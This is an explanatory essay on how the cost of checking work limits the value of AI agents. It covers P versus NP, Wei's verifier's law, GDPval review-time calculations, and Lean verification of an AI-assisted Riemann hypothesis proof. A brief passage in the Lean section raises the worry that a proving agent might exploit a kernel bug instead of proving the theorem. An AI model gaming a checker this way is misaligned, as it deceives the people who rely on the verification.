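# Tasks that are cheap to check and tasks that are cheap to do: how the cost of checking limits the use of AI agents

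## What it means for checking to be cheaper than doing

Verification asymmetry is the difference between the time and effort needed to do a task and the time and effort needed to check a finished attempt. It matters for AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a browser or a code editor to carry out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. An agent may finish in minutes a job that would take a person days, but somebody still has to decide whether the result is good enough to use. If that decision takes as long as a person would have needed to do the job, most of the saving disappears.

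In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) showed that tasks differ widely in how much effort checking takes compared with doing. A sudoku can take half an hour to solve, because the solver has to try many candidates. Checking a filled grid takes a minute or two, since a person only has to confirm that each row, column and box holds every digit from 1 to 9 and that the printed clues are unchanged. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, because the checker goes through the same 900 columns and carries. Looking at only the last ten columns is quicker, but would miss a mistake in any of the other 890. Wei's invented diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", takes seconds to propose, but finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years.

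The doing cost (H) is the time or money a competent person needs to do the task unaided. The checking cost (R) is the time or money a competent person needs to decide whether a finished attempt is good enough. The check-to-do ratio (R/H) is the checking cost divided by the doing cost. It is near 0 for the sudoku and near 1 for the long sum.

The ratio is enormous for the diet only if the task is to propose one. If the task is to deliver a diet with evidence that it works, a competent person also has to run the trial, so doing the task takes years and the ratio drops back towards 1. The ratio therefore depends on what counts as doing the job. This is ambiguous in a lot of professional work. For example, a recommendation that takes an afternoon to write may take far longer to validate.

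Wei also notes that essays can take longer to fact-check than to write, and cites Brandolini's law, the adage that refuting bullshit takes ten times as much energy as producing it. Alberto Brandolini, an Italian programmer, coined the adage in 2013. Nobody measured the factor of ten, but an agent that writes essays still makes claims easier to produce without, by itself, making them easier to refute.

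### The root of the idea in computer science

Computer scientists have studied a strict version of this asymmetry since the early 1970s. They call an algorithm fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some polynomial in the input length n, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a fast algorithm can solve, and NP contains those for which a fast algorithm can confirm a "yes" when given the right supporting evidence.

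Cook (2022) gives the exact definition in *The P versus NP Problem*. A problem is in NP if there is a fast "checking relation" between a question and a candidate piece of evidence, such that the answer is "yes" exactly when some candidate of reasonable (polynomial) length passes the check. A candidate that passes is called a certificate. For example, suppose the question is whether 8,051 is composite, meaning that it is a product of smaller whole numbers. Finding a divisor by hand takes a while, but if 83 is supplied as the certificate, one division shows that the answer is yes, since 83 × 97 = 8,051. The word also has a looser sense outside complexity theory, and that sense is the one that matters for agents. There, a certificate is any extra material delivered with an answer that makes the answer quick to check, such as a formal proof of a theorem or an input that reliably crashes a program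 somebody claims is faulty.

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives a larger example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Suppose somebody at Facebook's parent company has to find 300 users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups of 300, and there are far too many to try. But checking a proposed list of 300 names only requires looking up 44,850 pairs, which a computer can do almost at once.

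The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P. It was still open in December 2026, but most specialists believe the answer is no, which would mean that some problems are much harder to solve than to check. Fortnow shares that belief but warns that the formal answer might not match how hard the problems are in practice. P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use, or the two classes could differ while software already works well on the cases people care about.

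This theory does not show that everyday work is easy to check. Membership in NP does not determine the check-to-do ratio. Every problem in P is also in NP, so long addition counts as quickly checkable even though checking it saves no work. A program can also be "fast" in the formal sense but too slow to use. Cook notes that a program that needs n¹⁰⁰ steps could never finish on an input of length 10.

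Certificates in NP also prove only "yes" answers. The list of 300 names proves that the group exists, but if a searcher finds no such group, there is no known proof of comparable length that none exists. The blog post *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* raises this difficulty with the question "how do you know whether you've looked hard enough?" Similarly, a claim that software has no flaws is harder to check than a claim that it has one.

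Mathematics sometimes provides a short proof that a solution is the best possible. Suppose a planner wants to make x + y as large as possible while keeping 2x + y at or below 4 and x + 2y at or below 5. A program returns x = 1 and y = 2, for a total of 3. The planner could try other values forever, but adding the two limits together gives 3x + 3y ≤ 9, so no solution can beat 3. The instruction "add the limits and divide by three" is a certificate that nothing better exists. Large planning problems of this type also have certificates, so a phone can confirm a solution that took a powerful computer to find. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) describes programs that deliver a certificate with every output, so that the user can check that the output is correct without trusting the program.

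The biggest obstacle is that all of this requires an exact rule for what counts as a good answer. Cook points out that even a machine that could solve every NP problem would help with designing aircraft wings, creating physical theories or composing music only as far as somebody could find an efficient way to recognise a good result. Nobody has written down an exact rule for judging a market analysis or a policy memo.

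### Three things that "checking" can mean

*LLM's Verification Problem* (2026), a blog post on how users can tell whether an AI system's answer is right, describes a realistic job. Someone wants the number in row 2, column 3 of a particular table from each of a million PDF files. The tables have irregular names, and some are blurry images. An AI system can do this, but to check one of its answers, a person has to open the file, find the table and read off the number, which means repeating the original task.

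The ratio here would fall if the system also returned the page number and a picture of the table with the cell outlined. The picture is a kind of certificate, and it helps with one kind of checking, which is testing the work against a specification, an exact statement of what the work must achieve. In this case, the specification is that each number must match row 2, column 3 of the correct table.

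Checking can also mean judging whether the specification was right. For example, row 2 might show revenue before tax in some files and after tax in others. Every number could then match its cell, but the collection as a whole would be useless. A checker who doesn't know what the numbers are for won't find this problem by comparing more of them with their cells.

Checking can also mean confirming that nothing was left out. Suppose some files have a corrected version of the table in an appendix. A reviewer who reads only the pages the system cited will miss it. Finding it requires reading the whole file, so the outlined picture doesn't reduce the reviewer's work on this part of the job.

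Wei observes that building a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers many years, whereas any layperson can quickly verify that it works properly. This is true of what appears on the screen, but a layperson clicking through the pages does not learn whether the site stores passwords safely or would stay up with a million people on it. Testing for these requirements takes specialists, and somebody has to think of each requirement before anyone can test it.

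### The verifier's law

Wei is mainly interested in what AI can learn. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training uses an automatic score to strengthen whatever led to the better attempts. Developers can train AI this way on tasks that are easy to verify, because they can score the attempts. From this Wei derives the "verifier's law": how easily developers can train AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei also predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.

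Wei breaks verifiability into five properties:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank solutions by how good they are, beyond sorting them into right and wrong.

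The argument for the law is that these properties let a model learn a lot from each round of training and go through many rounds. Wei's evidence is that nearly all AI benchmarks have the first four properties, and AI had solved most of them by 2025. But Wei also says that a benchmark without those properties would have struggled to become popular, which weakens this evidence. A better example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and improves on the best. It suits problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons, where a computer can score any proposed arrangement and rank it against the others.

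"Law" is a strong word for this, and nobody has measured the proportionality. Factoring shows how much the law depends on the condition "possible to solve". Checking a proposed pair of factors for the product of two 1,000-digit primes takes a split second, but finding them is practically impossible. Checking a wrong guess also doesn't show how wrong it was, so the task lacks the fifth property, and a model can learn little from its failures. Quick checking helps training most when the check shows which of two bad attempts was better.

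Wei notes that people can also make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. Anyone with the answer key can mark a competition maths problem at a glance. Reading a stranger's code is tedious, but running a good suite of tests is a quick way to check it. Preparation helps less with a request such as "Name a Dutch soccer player". A list of famous Dutch players speeds up checking, but someone still has to look up any answer that isn't on it.

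Whether the preparation is worthwhile depends on how often people use it. If a test suite takes ten hours to write and each check then takes a minute, the total checking time is about a minute and a half per attempt over a thousand attempts, but ten hours and a minute for a single attempt. An answer key for a one-off problem doesn't help, because making the key means solving the problem.

A task that developers can check during training may be one that users cannot check later. The blog post *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes a coding task that comes with tests from a competition maths problem that only someone with the answers can mark. Developers can train a model on thousands of maths problems with answer keys, but a user who later brings a new problem has no key. The training may well have made the model good at such problems, but the user still cannot tell whether this particular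 answer is right. The verifier's law concerns what developers can train AI to do, whereas whether someone can sensibly hand over a piece of work depends on how hard it is for that person to check the result.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic model around the same split. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, with the cost of having a human verify the result. In their model, verification costs more when the expert's wage is higher or the outcome takes longer to learn, and less when the expert has more experience. A compiler reports an error in milliseconds, while it may take years to find out whether a venture capital investment succeeded. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify fall in what they call the "Runaway Risk Zone", where firms have a reason to use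 agents without adequate checks. The model is theoretical and does not establish how much real work falls in that zone, but it does explain why better agents alone would not eliminate it.

### Loud and silent errors

Suppose an agent enters a company's travel receipts into a spreadsheet, sorted by month. The spreadsheet adds up to £47,910, but the bank statement shows £48,210 of spending. An accountant sees the mismatch and sends the file back. This is a loud error, one that somebody notices before the work is used. Now suppose the totals match, but the agent has entered each hotel bill under the month it was paid instead of the month of the stay, which the company uses for budgeting. The monthly figures are wrong, but nothing about the file looks odd. This is a silent error, because nobody notices it before the figures go into the budget.

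Comparing the totals is a cheap check, and the second spreadsheet passes it. A bad attempt that passes a check is a false pass. If 80 out of 100 such spreadsheets are good enough to use, the agent's success rate (w) is 0.8. If the comparison catches 15 of the 20 bad ones, its detection share (d) is 0.75, and the other five are false passes. The loss (L) is the cost of using a bad spreadsheet without noticing that it is bad, and the agent cost (M) is the time or money the agent uses to produce one attempt. Whether delegation is worthwhile depends on these four quantities as well as the doing cost and the checking cost.

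Fail-loud design means building an agent's workflow so that errors stop the work or raise a flag instead of passing unnoticed. For the spreadsheet, a short script could hold back the file until the totals agree. The company could also require the agent to list every hotel bill whose stay and payment fall in different months, and to ask which month to use. That would expose the error, but only because somebody anticipated the problem with hotel bills. If the agent makes an assumption that nobody anticipated, the file still goes through, and someone has to go back to the receipts to find the mistake.

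## Office work in GDPval and what a check costs

GDPval is a benchmark of office work that OpenAI introduced in September 2025. It gives figures for what the same tasks cost to do and to check.

### How OpenAI measured doing and checking

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built *GDPval* around 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. They chose occupations that account for a lot of pay and consist mostly of computer work, including law, nursing, accounting and film editing. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task asks for a deliverable, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck, and usually comes with reference files. The figures below are for the 220 tasks that OpenAI released, five per occupation.

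In one task, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis reproduces in *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a technician for a touring band has to draw a one-page stage plot. The plot has to show five musicians with their microphones, amplifiers and monitor speakers, and list every input and output. Anyone can quickly check that the file is a single landscape page with all five musicians on it. Confirming that the drummer's speaker carries both singers' voices takes longer, because the reviewer has to compare the drawing with the request line by line. Only someone who has set up a lot of stages can judge whether the crew at the next venue would find the plot clear.

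Professionals from the relevant occupation graded the work by ranking unlabelled deliverables, some from AI models and one from a human expert. OpenAI ran each model three times on each task, and three graders judged each result. The comparison wasn't perfectly blind because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, so the rankings depend noticeably on who does the grading. An experimental automated grader agreed with the human graders 66% of the time.

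Doing a GDPval task took an average of 404 minutes (H) and checking it took 109 minutes (R), a check-to-do ratio of about 0.27. At median US wages, doing a task costs $361 and checking it costs $86.

The two averages come from different kinds of evidence. The professionals reported their own doing times, which other professionals then reviewed, and Patwardhan and colleagues warn that these reports may be too high or too low. The reviewing times come from software that recorded how long graders spent on a task the first time they saw it. Another table in the paper gives a mean doing time of 9.49 hours, or 569 minutes, for the same 220 tasks, with a median of five hours. At 569 minutes the ratio would be 0.19. The calculations below use the 404-minute average because OpenAI's published speedups do, but the true ratio could easily be somewhat different.

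The 109 minutes are also only a rough guide to how long a manager would take. A grader had to read an unfamiliar request, compare at least two deliverables and write a justification. A manager who set the task can skip most of that. But graders could compare the work with a human expert's version, which makes it much easier to notice that something is missing, and they faced no consequences for errors they overlooked. The software also recorded only when they stopped, and they may not have found every problem by then.

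### The break-even success rate

Suppose a professional lets an agent try a task, reviews the result, and does the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough. The attempt takes M minutes and the review takes R minutes, whatever happens. With probability 1 − w the attempt is bad, and the professional then spends another H minutes. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore put the expected time at:

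M + R + (1 − w)H

Working unaided takes H, so trying the agent first saves time only if the formula gives less than H. This simplifies to w > (M + R)/H. GPT-5, OpenAI's best model at the time, took about 4.5 minutes per task, so its break-even success rate was 113.5/404, or about 28%. Review accounts for about 109 of those 113.5 minutes. If checking took no time, the break-even rate would be about 1 in 90.

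The professional can also ask for more attempts before giving up. A second attempt is necessary only if the first one fails, which has probability 1 − w. A third has probability (1 − w)², and so on. The professional does the task by hand only if all n attempts fail, so the expected time is:

(M + R)(1 − (1 − w)ⁿ)/w + (1 − w)ⁿH

As n grows, this approaches (M + R)/w, which is less than H exactly when w > (M + R)/H, the same condition as before. Retrying therefore can't make an agent below the break-even rate save time. Each extra attempt takes M + R minutes and saves only wH minutes on average, so the loss grows.

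Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the speedup for four OpenAI models, where 1x means that the professional would have been just as fast alone:

| Model | Win rate | Ignoring review | One try | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 0.87x | 0.46x |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1.02x | 1.06x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 1.08x | 1.28x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 1.12x | 1.39x |

OpenAI said in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) that models could do the GDPval tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but warned that this figure left out human oversight. When oversight is included, GPT-5's speedup falls from 90x to 1.12x. GPT-4o worked 327 times as fast as a professional, but with oversight, using it would have slowed the professional down.

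The last column assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of success. Patwardhan and colleagues think this is too harsh on the models, because a professional can improve the instructions after a failure and gets quicker at reviewing. But the assumption may also be too generous. If an agent always succeeded on 39% of tasks and always failed on the others, its average success rate would match GPT-5's, but a second attempt would never help. A professional who allowed one would spend an average of 429 minutes per task, which is longer than doing everything by hand.

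Using averages also distorts the one-try column, because win rates were highest on tasks of up to two hours and declined steadily on longer ones. If an agent gets a one-hour task right and an eleven-hour task wrong, the average task takes six hours and the success rate is 50%, so the formula predicts three hours of rework per task. The real figure is five and a half. Putting GDPval's averages into the formula reproduces the published speedups, so those speedups are probably a bit too high.

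Counting every loss as a failure causes a larger error in the other direction. The win rate measures how often graders preferred the model's work to an expert's, and work can lose that comparison and still be usable. When OpenAI asked other professionals to look again at GPT-5 deliverables that had lost, they rated about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. They considered most of the rest usable but weaker than the human version, and some better than it. If only the bad or catastrophic ones count as failures, GPT-5's success rate rises from 39% to about 82%, and its one-try speedup rises from 1.12x to about 2.2x. A law firm and a small shop could reasonably choose different standards and reach quite different conclusions about whether GPT-5 was worth using.

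### Recomputing the speedup for newer models

Newer models have replaced all four of these. GPT-5.2 beat or tied professionals in 70.9% of comparisons, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2*. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

The newer rates count ties as successes, and the old figures probably do too, although Patwardhan and colleagues define the win rate as how often graders rated the model's work better. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* compares the 70.9% for GPT-5.2 with 38.8% for GPT-5, which is almost the same as the 39.0% in the table.

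Newer models may take longer over each task. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 worked at more than 11 times the speed of professionals, which means up to 37 minutes per task. At 37 minutes, and with review still taking 109 minutes, GPT-5.2 gives a speedup of about 1.5x with one try and 2.0x with repeated tries. GPT-5.5 would give about 2.0x and 2.3x if it also needed 37 minutes, or 2.3x and 3.0x if it needed only 4.5 minutes. The success rate more than doubled between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but a professional who reviews everything would only have gone from saving a tenth of the time to saving a bit more than half.

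April's 84.9% seems to be the latest win rate on the original scale. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) instead listed results from GDPval-AA. This is Artificial Analysis's version of the benchmark, in which AI models are the judges. The launch page for the next flagship, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, has no GDPval win rate.

GDPval-AA uses Elo ratings, in which a gap in points corresponds to an expected share of wins. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) set human performance at 1,000 points. OpenAI's July page lists GPT-5.5 at 1,494 points and GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,748. By the standard Elo formula, GPT-5.5's 494-point lead over humans means it would win about 94% of comparisons. That is well above the 84.9% OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.5, so the ratings can't be used in place of w.

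They do show that models kept improving after April, although unevenly. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) put GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on this benchmark. By late November, Claude Opus 5.5 led the leaderboard with 1,866 points, but Artificial Analysis had re-anchored the scale to an AI model by then. A reasonable guess is that the best agents succeed on 90% of tasks like these.

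### How review limits the speedup

Take an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and needs 4.5 minutes per attempt. On average, redoing its failures costs 40.4 minutes per task. The speedup then depends on how long the review takes:

| Review time | Expected total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 48.9 minutes | 8.3x |
| 109 minutes | 153.9 minutes | 2.6x |
| 404 minutes | 448.9 minutes | 0.9x |

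The agent is equally good in all three rows. In the first, the reviewer might only have to run a set of tests. In the last, checking means repeating the work, and the firm would do better without the agent.

A perfect agent wouldn't remove this limit. If w = 1, nobody has to redo anything, but M + R minutes remain, so the speedup can't exceed H/(M + R) as long as somebody reviews every result. With GDPval's figures, that is 404/113.5, or about 3.6x. Making the agent instantaneous as well would raise it only to 3.7x. Halving the review time would help more, taking the agent with a 90% success rate from 2.6x to 4.1x, which is more than a perfect agent could achieve with the full review.

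Agents can do some of the checking themselves. Over half of the PDF files that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. After OpenAI told it to convert its documents into images and inspect them before handing them in, the squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the win rate rose by five percentage points. This kind of check takes none of the professional's time, but it won't catch a sales figure from the wrong year, so someone still has to compare the content with the reference files.

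The limit of 3.6x is too low in one respect. Patwardhan and colleagues note that they didn't count the time a supervisor would often spend reviewing human work, or allow for the possibility that the human's work is bad too. If reviewing a professional's work also takes 109 minutes, the total human time is 513 minutes, and the limit rises to about 4.5x.

The 3.6x limit is also too high because the formula leaves out the time it takes to explain the task. GDPval's requests contain all the context a model needs, and their writers revised them over several rounds of review. When OpenAI tried shorter requests, averaging 42% of the original length, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. Many managers have never written down what they want in that much detail. If writing it down takes half an hour per task, the limit falls to 2.8x.

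### When a review is worth its cost

The limit no longer applies if people stop reviewing every result. Whether they should stop depends on the loss (L) from using a bad result without noticing. Patwardhan and colleagues left this loss out of their calculation but acknowledged that catastrophic mistakes can be disproportionately expensive. The condition derived here extends their formula and isn't in their paper.

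Without a review, the expected cost of handing over a task is M + (1 − w)L. With a review, the firm pays R every time. The reviewer catches a share d of the bad attempts, and each of those costs H to redo. The others get through and cost L each. The expected cost is then M + R + (1 − w)(dH + (1 − d)L). Comparing the two, a review is worth its cost if:

(1 − w)d(L − H) > R

Here (1 − w)d is the probability that the result is bad and the reviewer notices, and L − H is the amount saved by noticing. All the costs have to be in the same unit, either time or money.

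If reviewers catch every error (d = 1), review is worthwhile at a 90% success rate when an unnoticed error causes a loss of more than 1,494 minutes, about 3.7 times H. At 99%, the threshold is 11,304 minutes, about 28 times H. In GDPval's dollar figures, the thresholds are $1,221 and $8,961. Review is harder to justify at the higher success rate because it takes just as long but finds a bad result only a tenth as often.

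L is an average over all bad results, so a few very expensive ones can make up most of it. The professionals who re-examined GPT-5's losing deliverables rated about 3% of them catastrophic, or roughly a tenth of the unusable ones. This category covers things like a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Suppose a catastrophic result costs a firm $50,000 and a merely bad one costs $500. The average loss is then $5,450, so the firm should review everything at a success rate of 90% and nothing at 99%. But at 99%, a $50,000 mistake would still get through unreviewed about once in every thousand tasks. The condition only compares averages, so a firm that couldn't survive such a mistake shouldn't rely on it.

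A review can also be partial. Suppose a ten-minute check catches 40% of bad results. At a success rate of 99%, the check is worth doing if an unnoticed error costs more than about 7 times H, while the threshold for the full review is 28 times H. So a firm that has rightly given up on full reviews may still have good reason to run a quick check.

### Knowing when to stop checking

These calculations treat R as fixed, but reviewers have to decide for themselves when they have checked enough. Karen Feigh of Georgia Tech studies how people work with automated systems. In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden — and a drag on productivity* (2026), which the Kansas Press Association carried, Feigh uses the term "verification burden" for the time and mental energy that people spend deciding whether AI output is accurate and appropriate.

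The writer of a report generally knows when it is finished, but a checker has no obvious point at which to stop, because they don't know whether the report contains an error, where it might be or what it would look like. Feigh compares this to airport security, where inspectors miss unusual threats more often than common ones because it is easy to conclude that a rare threat isn't there.

In principle, the condition for a worthwhile review also determines when to stop. Suppose the success rate is 90% and an unnoticed error costs ten times H. Another ten minutes of checking is then worthwhile if it raises the share of errors caught by about three percentage points. In practice, a reviewer can't know whether it will do so for a particular market analysis. An hour of checking may turn up nothing because the analysis is fine or because the reviewer has been looking in the wrong places.

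Feigh writes that when automation usually performs well, checking can feel unproductive and people may gradually pay less attention. Reviewers would then catch a smaller share of bad results as the success rate rises. If they caught only half of the bad results from an agent with a 99% success rate, an unnoticed error would have to cost about 55 times H to justify the full review, instead of 28 times.

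After a reviewer finds an error, somebody also has to correct it and check again. Feigh cites research in which people were less likely to fix a mistake the more work the fix required. The formulas above assume that every error a reviewer catches gets fixed, so they overstate the benefit of reviewing when some errors are caught but left unfixed.

Feigh doesn't think the existing studies establish a universal "tax" on using AI, and some have found real gains in office work. But people can misjudge their own gains. In a 2025 randomised trial that Feigh describes, experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI but believed they had been faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about current agents. The developers' mistaken belief is still a reason for firms to time their reviews, as OpenAI did with its graders, and not just ask staff whether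 the agent saves them time.

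## Mathematical proofs with and without a computer check

Professionals needed about a quarter as long to review a GDPval task as to do it. For a mathematical proof written in a format that a computer can check, that fraction can fall almost to zero. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. He released it as about 17 million lines of computer code, without a paper. Other people confirmed within a day that the proof was correct, although nobody could have read it in that time.

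The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that every point where the function equals zero has real part 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that people announce proofs every year and that almost all of them are wrong. An expert therefore has good reason not to spend months checking a new one, especially when its author admits, as Alpöge did, to not having mastered large parts of the argument.

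### How Lean checks a proof

The code is in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which people write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Leonardo de Moura created it in 2013, according to the Lean FRO, the non-profit that works on improving it. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) presents Lean's main attraction as Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has already checked and that new proofs can build on.

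A formal proof is one that has been checked, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, adds that a person could in theory do this by hand, but that there are too many steps.

A textbook might state without proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. A formal proof has to spell out each step. The two numbers are 2k and 2m, for some whole numbers k and m, so their sum is 2k + 2m. By the distributive law, xy + xz = x(y + z), this equals 2(k + m), which is even. To check the use of the distributive law, a computer substitutes 2 for x, k for y and m for z, and compares the symbols. It can do this without understanding the purpose of the proof.

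A small program at the centre of Lean, the kernel, makes these comparisons. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that Lean accepts no proof until the kernel has checked it. Outside the kernel, Lean has tools that search for the next step automatically. Faults in these tools don't put the result at risk, because the kernel checks the steps they produce. For the same reason, it makes no difference whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof.

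Finding a proof is hard because there are countless possible next steps and almost none of them lead to a proof. The kernel only processes the steps in the finished proof. Its running time depends on the proof's length and how much calculation each step needs, not on how long the search took. A Lean proof is thus a certificate in much the same sense as the list of 300 mutual friends.

The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds, using 64 processor threads. Another took just under 28 minutes on 80 threads. A person would need nearly twelve working years to read the code once at one line every five seconds. The check is too large for an old laptop, since the exported proof fills about 62 gigabytes and the faster checker needs about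 50 gigabytes of memory. But it takes very little time compared with the 167 years mathematicians had spent trying to prove the hypothesis.

### Whether the formal statement means the right thing

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London explained in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) how to interpret the claim that a computer has checked a proof. He recommends asking four questions about any Lean code, particularly if AI wrote it: whether the formal statement means the same as the theorem in ordinary mathematical language, whether Lean can compile the code, whether the compiled code really contains a proof of that statement, and whether the proof relies on a bug in the kernel. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four for Alpöge's proof.

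Only the question about the statement needs human judgement of the mathematics. Buzzard illustrates it with a short piece of Lean code that defines "FermatsLastTheorem" as the statement that aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. This looks like the famous theorem, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean compiles the code anyway, because the definition is grammatical and nobody has yet tried to prove the statement.

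A mistake that makes a formal statement false will be noticed, because no agent can deliver a valid proof of it, but a mistake that makes the statement too easy gives no such warning. Mathlib defines the Riemann hypothesis in a single line, which says that if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number s, and s is not 1 or one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. If the exceptions accidentally started at −4, the statement would be false, because the function is also 0 at −2. But if the line ended with "the real part of s is between 0 and 1", the statement would be one that mathematicians have known to be true since the 1890s. Lean would accept a proof of it under the name "RiemannHypothesis", and no amount of computing would expose the mistake.

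So somebody who knows the subject has to read the statement, along with the definitions it uses, such as Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. Here, experts in Lean and in number theory had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* a year before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have worded it to suit Claude's argument. Like a competition answer key, the statement can also be used to check any later attempt.

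Other statements are much harder to read. Buzzard gives the example of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, whose formal statement needed more than 10,000 lines of new definitions because Mathlib lacked the necessary concepts. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. About 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library determine what the theorem's formal statement means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

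According to Buzzard, the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is decent evidence, because a garbled definition would probably make the classification false and so impossible to prove. But it doesn't rule out a garbled definition that makes the theorem easier to prove.

Sometimes the mismatch is much more obvious. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them (13%), the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code that compiled could easily think it did.

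### What computers can settle

Compiling the code requires a big enough computer but no judgment about number theory. When Anthropic asked Buzzard for an outside look at an earlier project, a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, Buzzard's own machine quickly ran out of memory. Anthropic had to lend one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. Buzzard also ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because AI-written code could in principle delete files. For the Riemann hypothesis, dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same exported proof. Sutherland reported no errors in any of the code's 175,187 files.

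Code can compile without proving what its author says it proves. For instance, the 17 million lines could contain an altered definition of the zeta function or an extra axiom, which is an assumption that Lean accepts without proof. To rule this out, the communities wrote the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in a separate file that drew only on Mathlib. Two independent programs compared this statement with the theorem in Alpöge's code, and the statements matched. Sutherland also confirmed that the copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

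The kernel itself could still have a bug and accept something false. Breitner writes that very few serious bugs turned up for many years, but then powerful AI models became good at finding them, leading to a short spike of discoveries in 2026. Some people worried that an agent told to prove a theorem might exploit a bug instead if that were easier. Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being told to.

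The usual protection is to export the proof as plain data and run it through several checkers that different people wrote in different programming languages. They could all have bugs, but they probably don't all have the same one. Breitner built con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is sound. Con-leche was one of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof.

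Sutherland's first attempts to check the proof, with older versions of con-leche and a related program, ended without a verdict because those versions didn't support one construction in the code. The programs reported this and stopped, so Sutherland knew to use a newer version. A checker that skipped the unsupported part and accepted the rest would have been worse than no checker, because it would have appeared to verify the whole proof.

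Some slow checks had not finished when the communities declared "full confidence" on 21 November. Maier reports that Lean's own kernel was still working through the full export the next morning. But the kernel had already accepted each of the 175,187 files separately, and several other checkers had accepted the whole proof, so waiting for the slow checks would have added little confidence.

### What the certificate doesn't explain

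As of 22 November, according to Maier, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the length of the written version as 60,000 pages, far more than anyone is likely to read. Alpöge had announced that it was more than 250,000 pages long and too unreadable to be worth posting, but he said a few days later that the page count was a joke.

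How much this matters depends on what someone wants from the proof. Thousands of published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and the mathematicians who proved them can now drop that assumption without understanding any of Alpöge's code. A number theorist who hopes to adapt the method to another problem needs to know why it works. The specification "prove this statement" is enough for dropping the assumption, but it leaves out most of what the number theorist wants.

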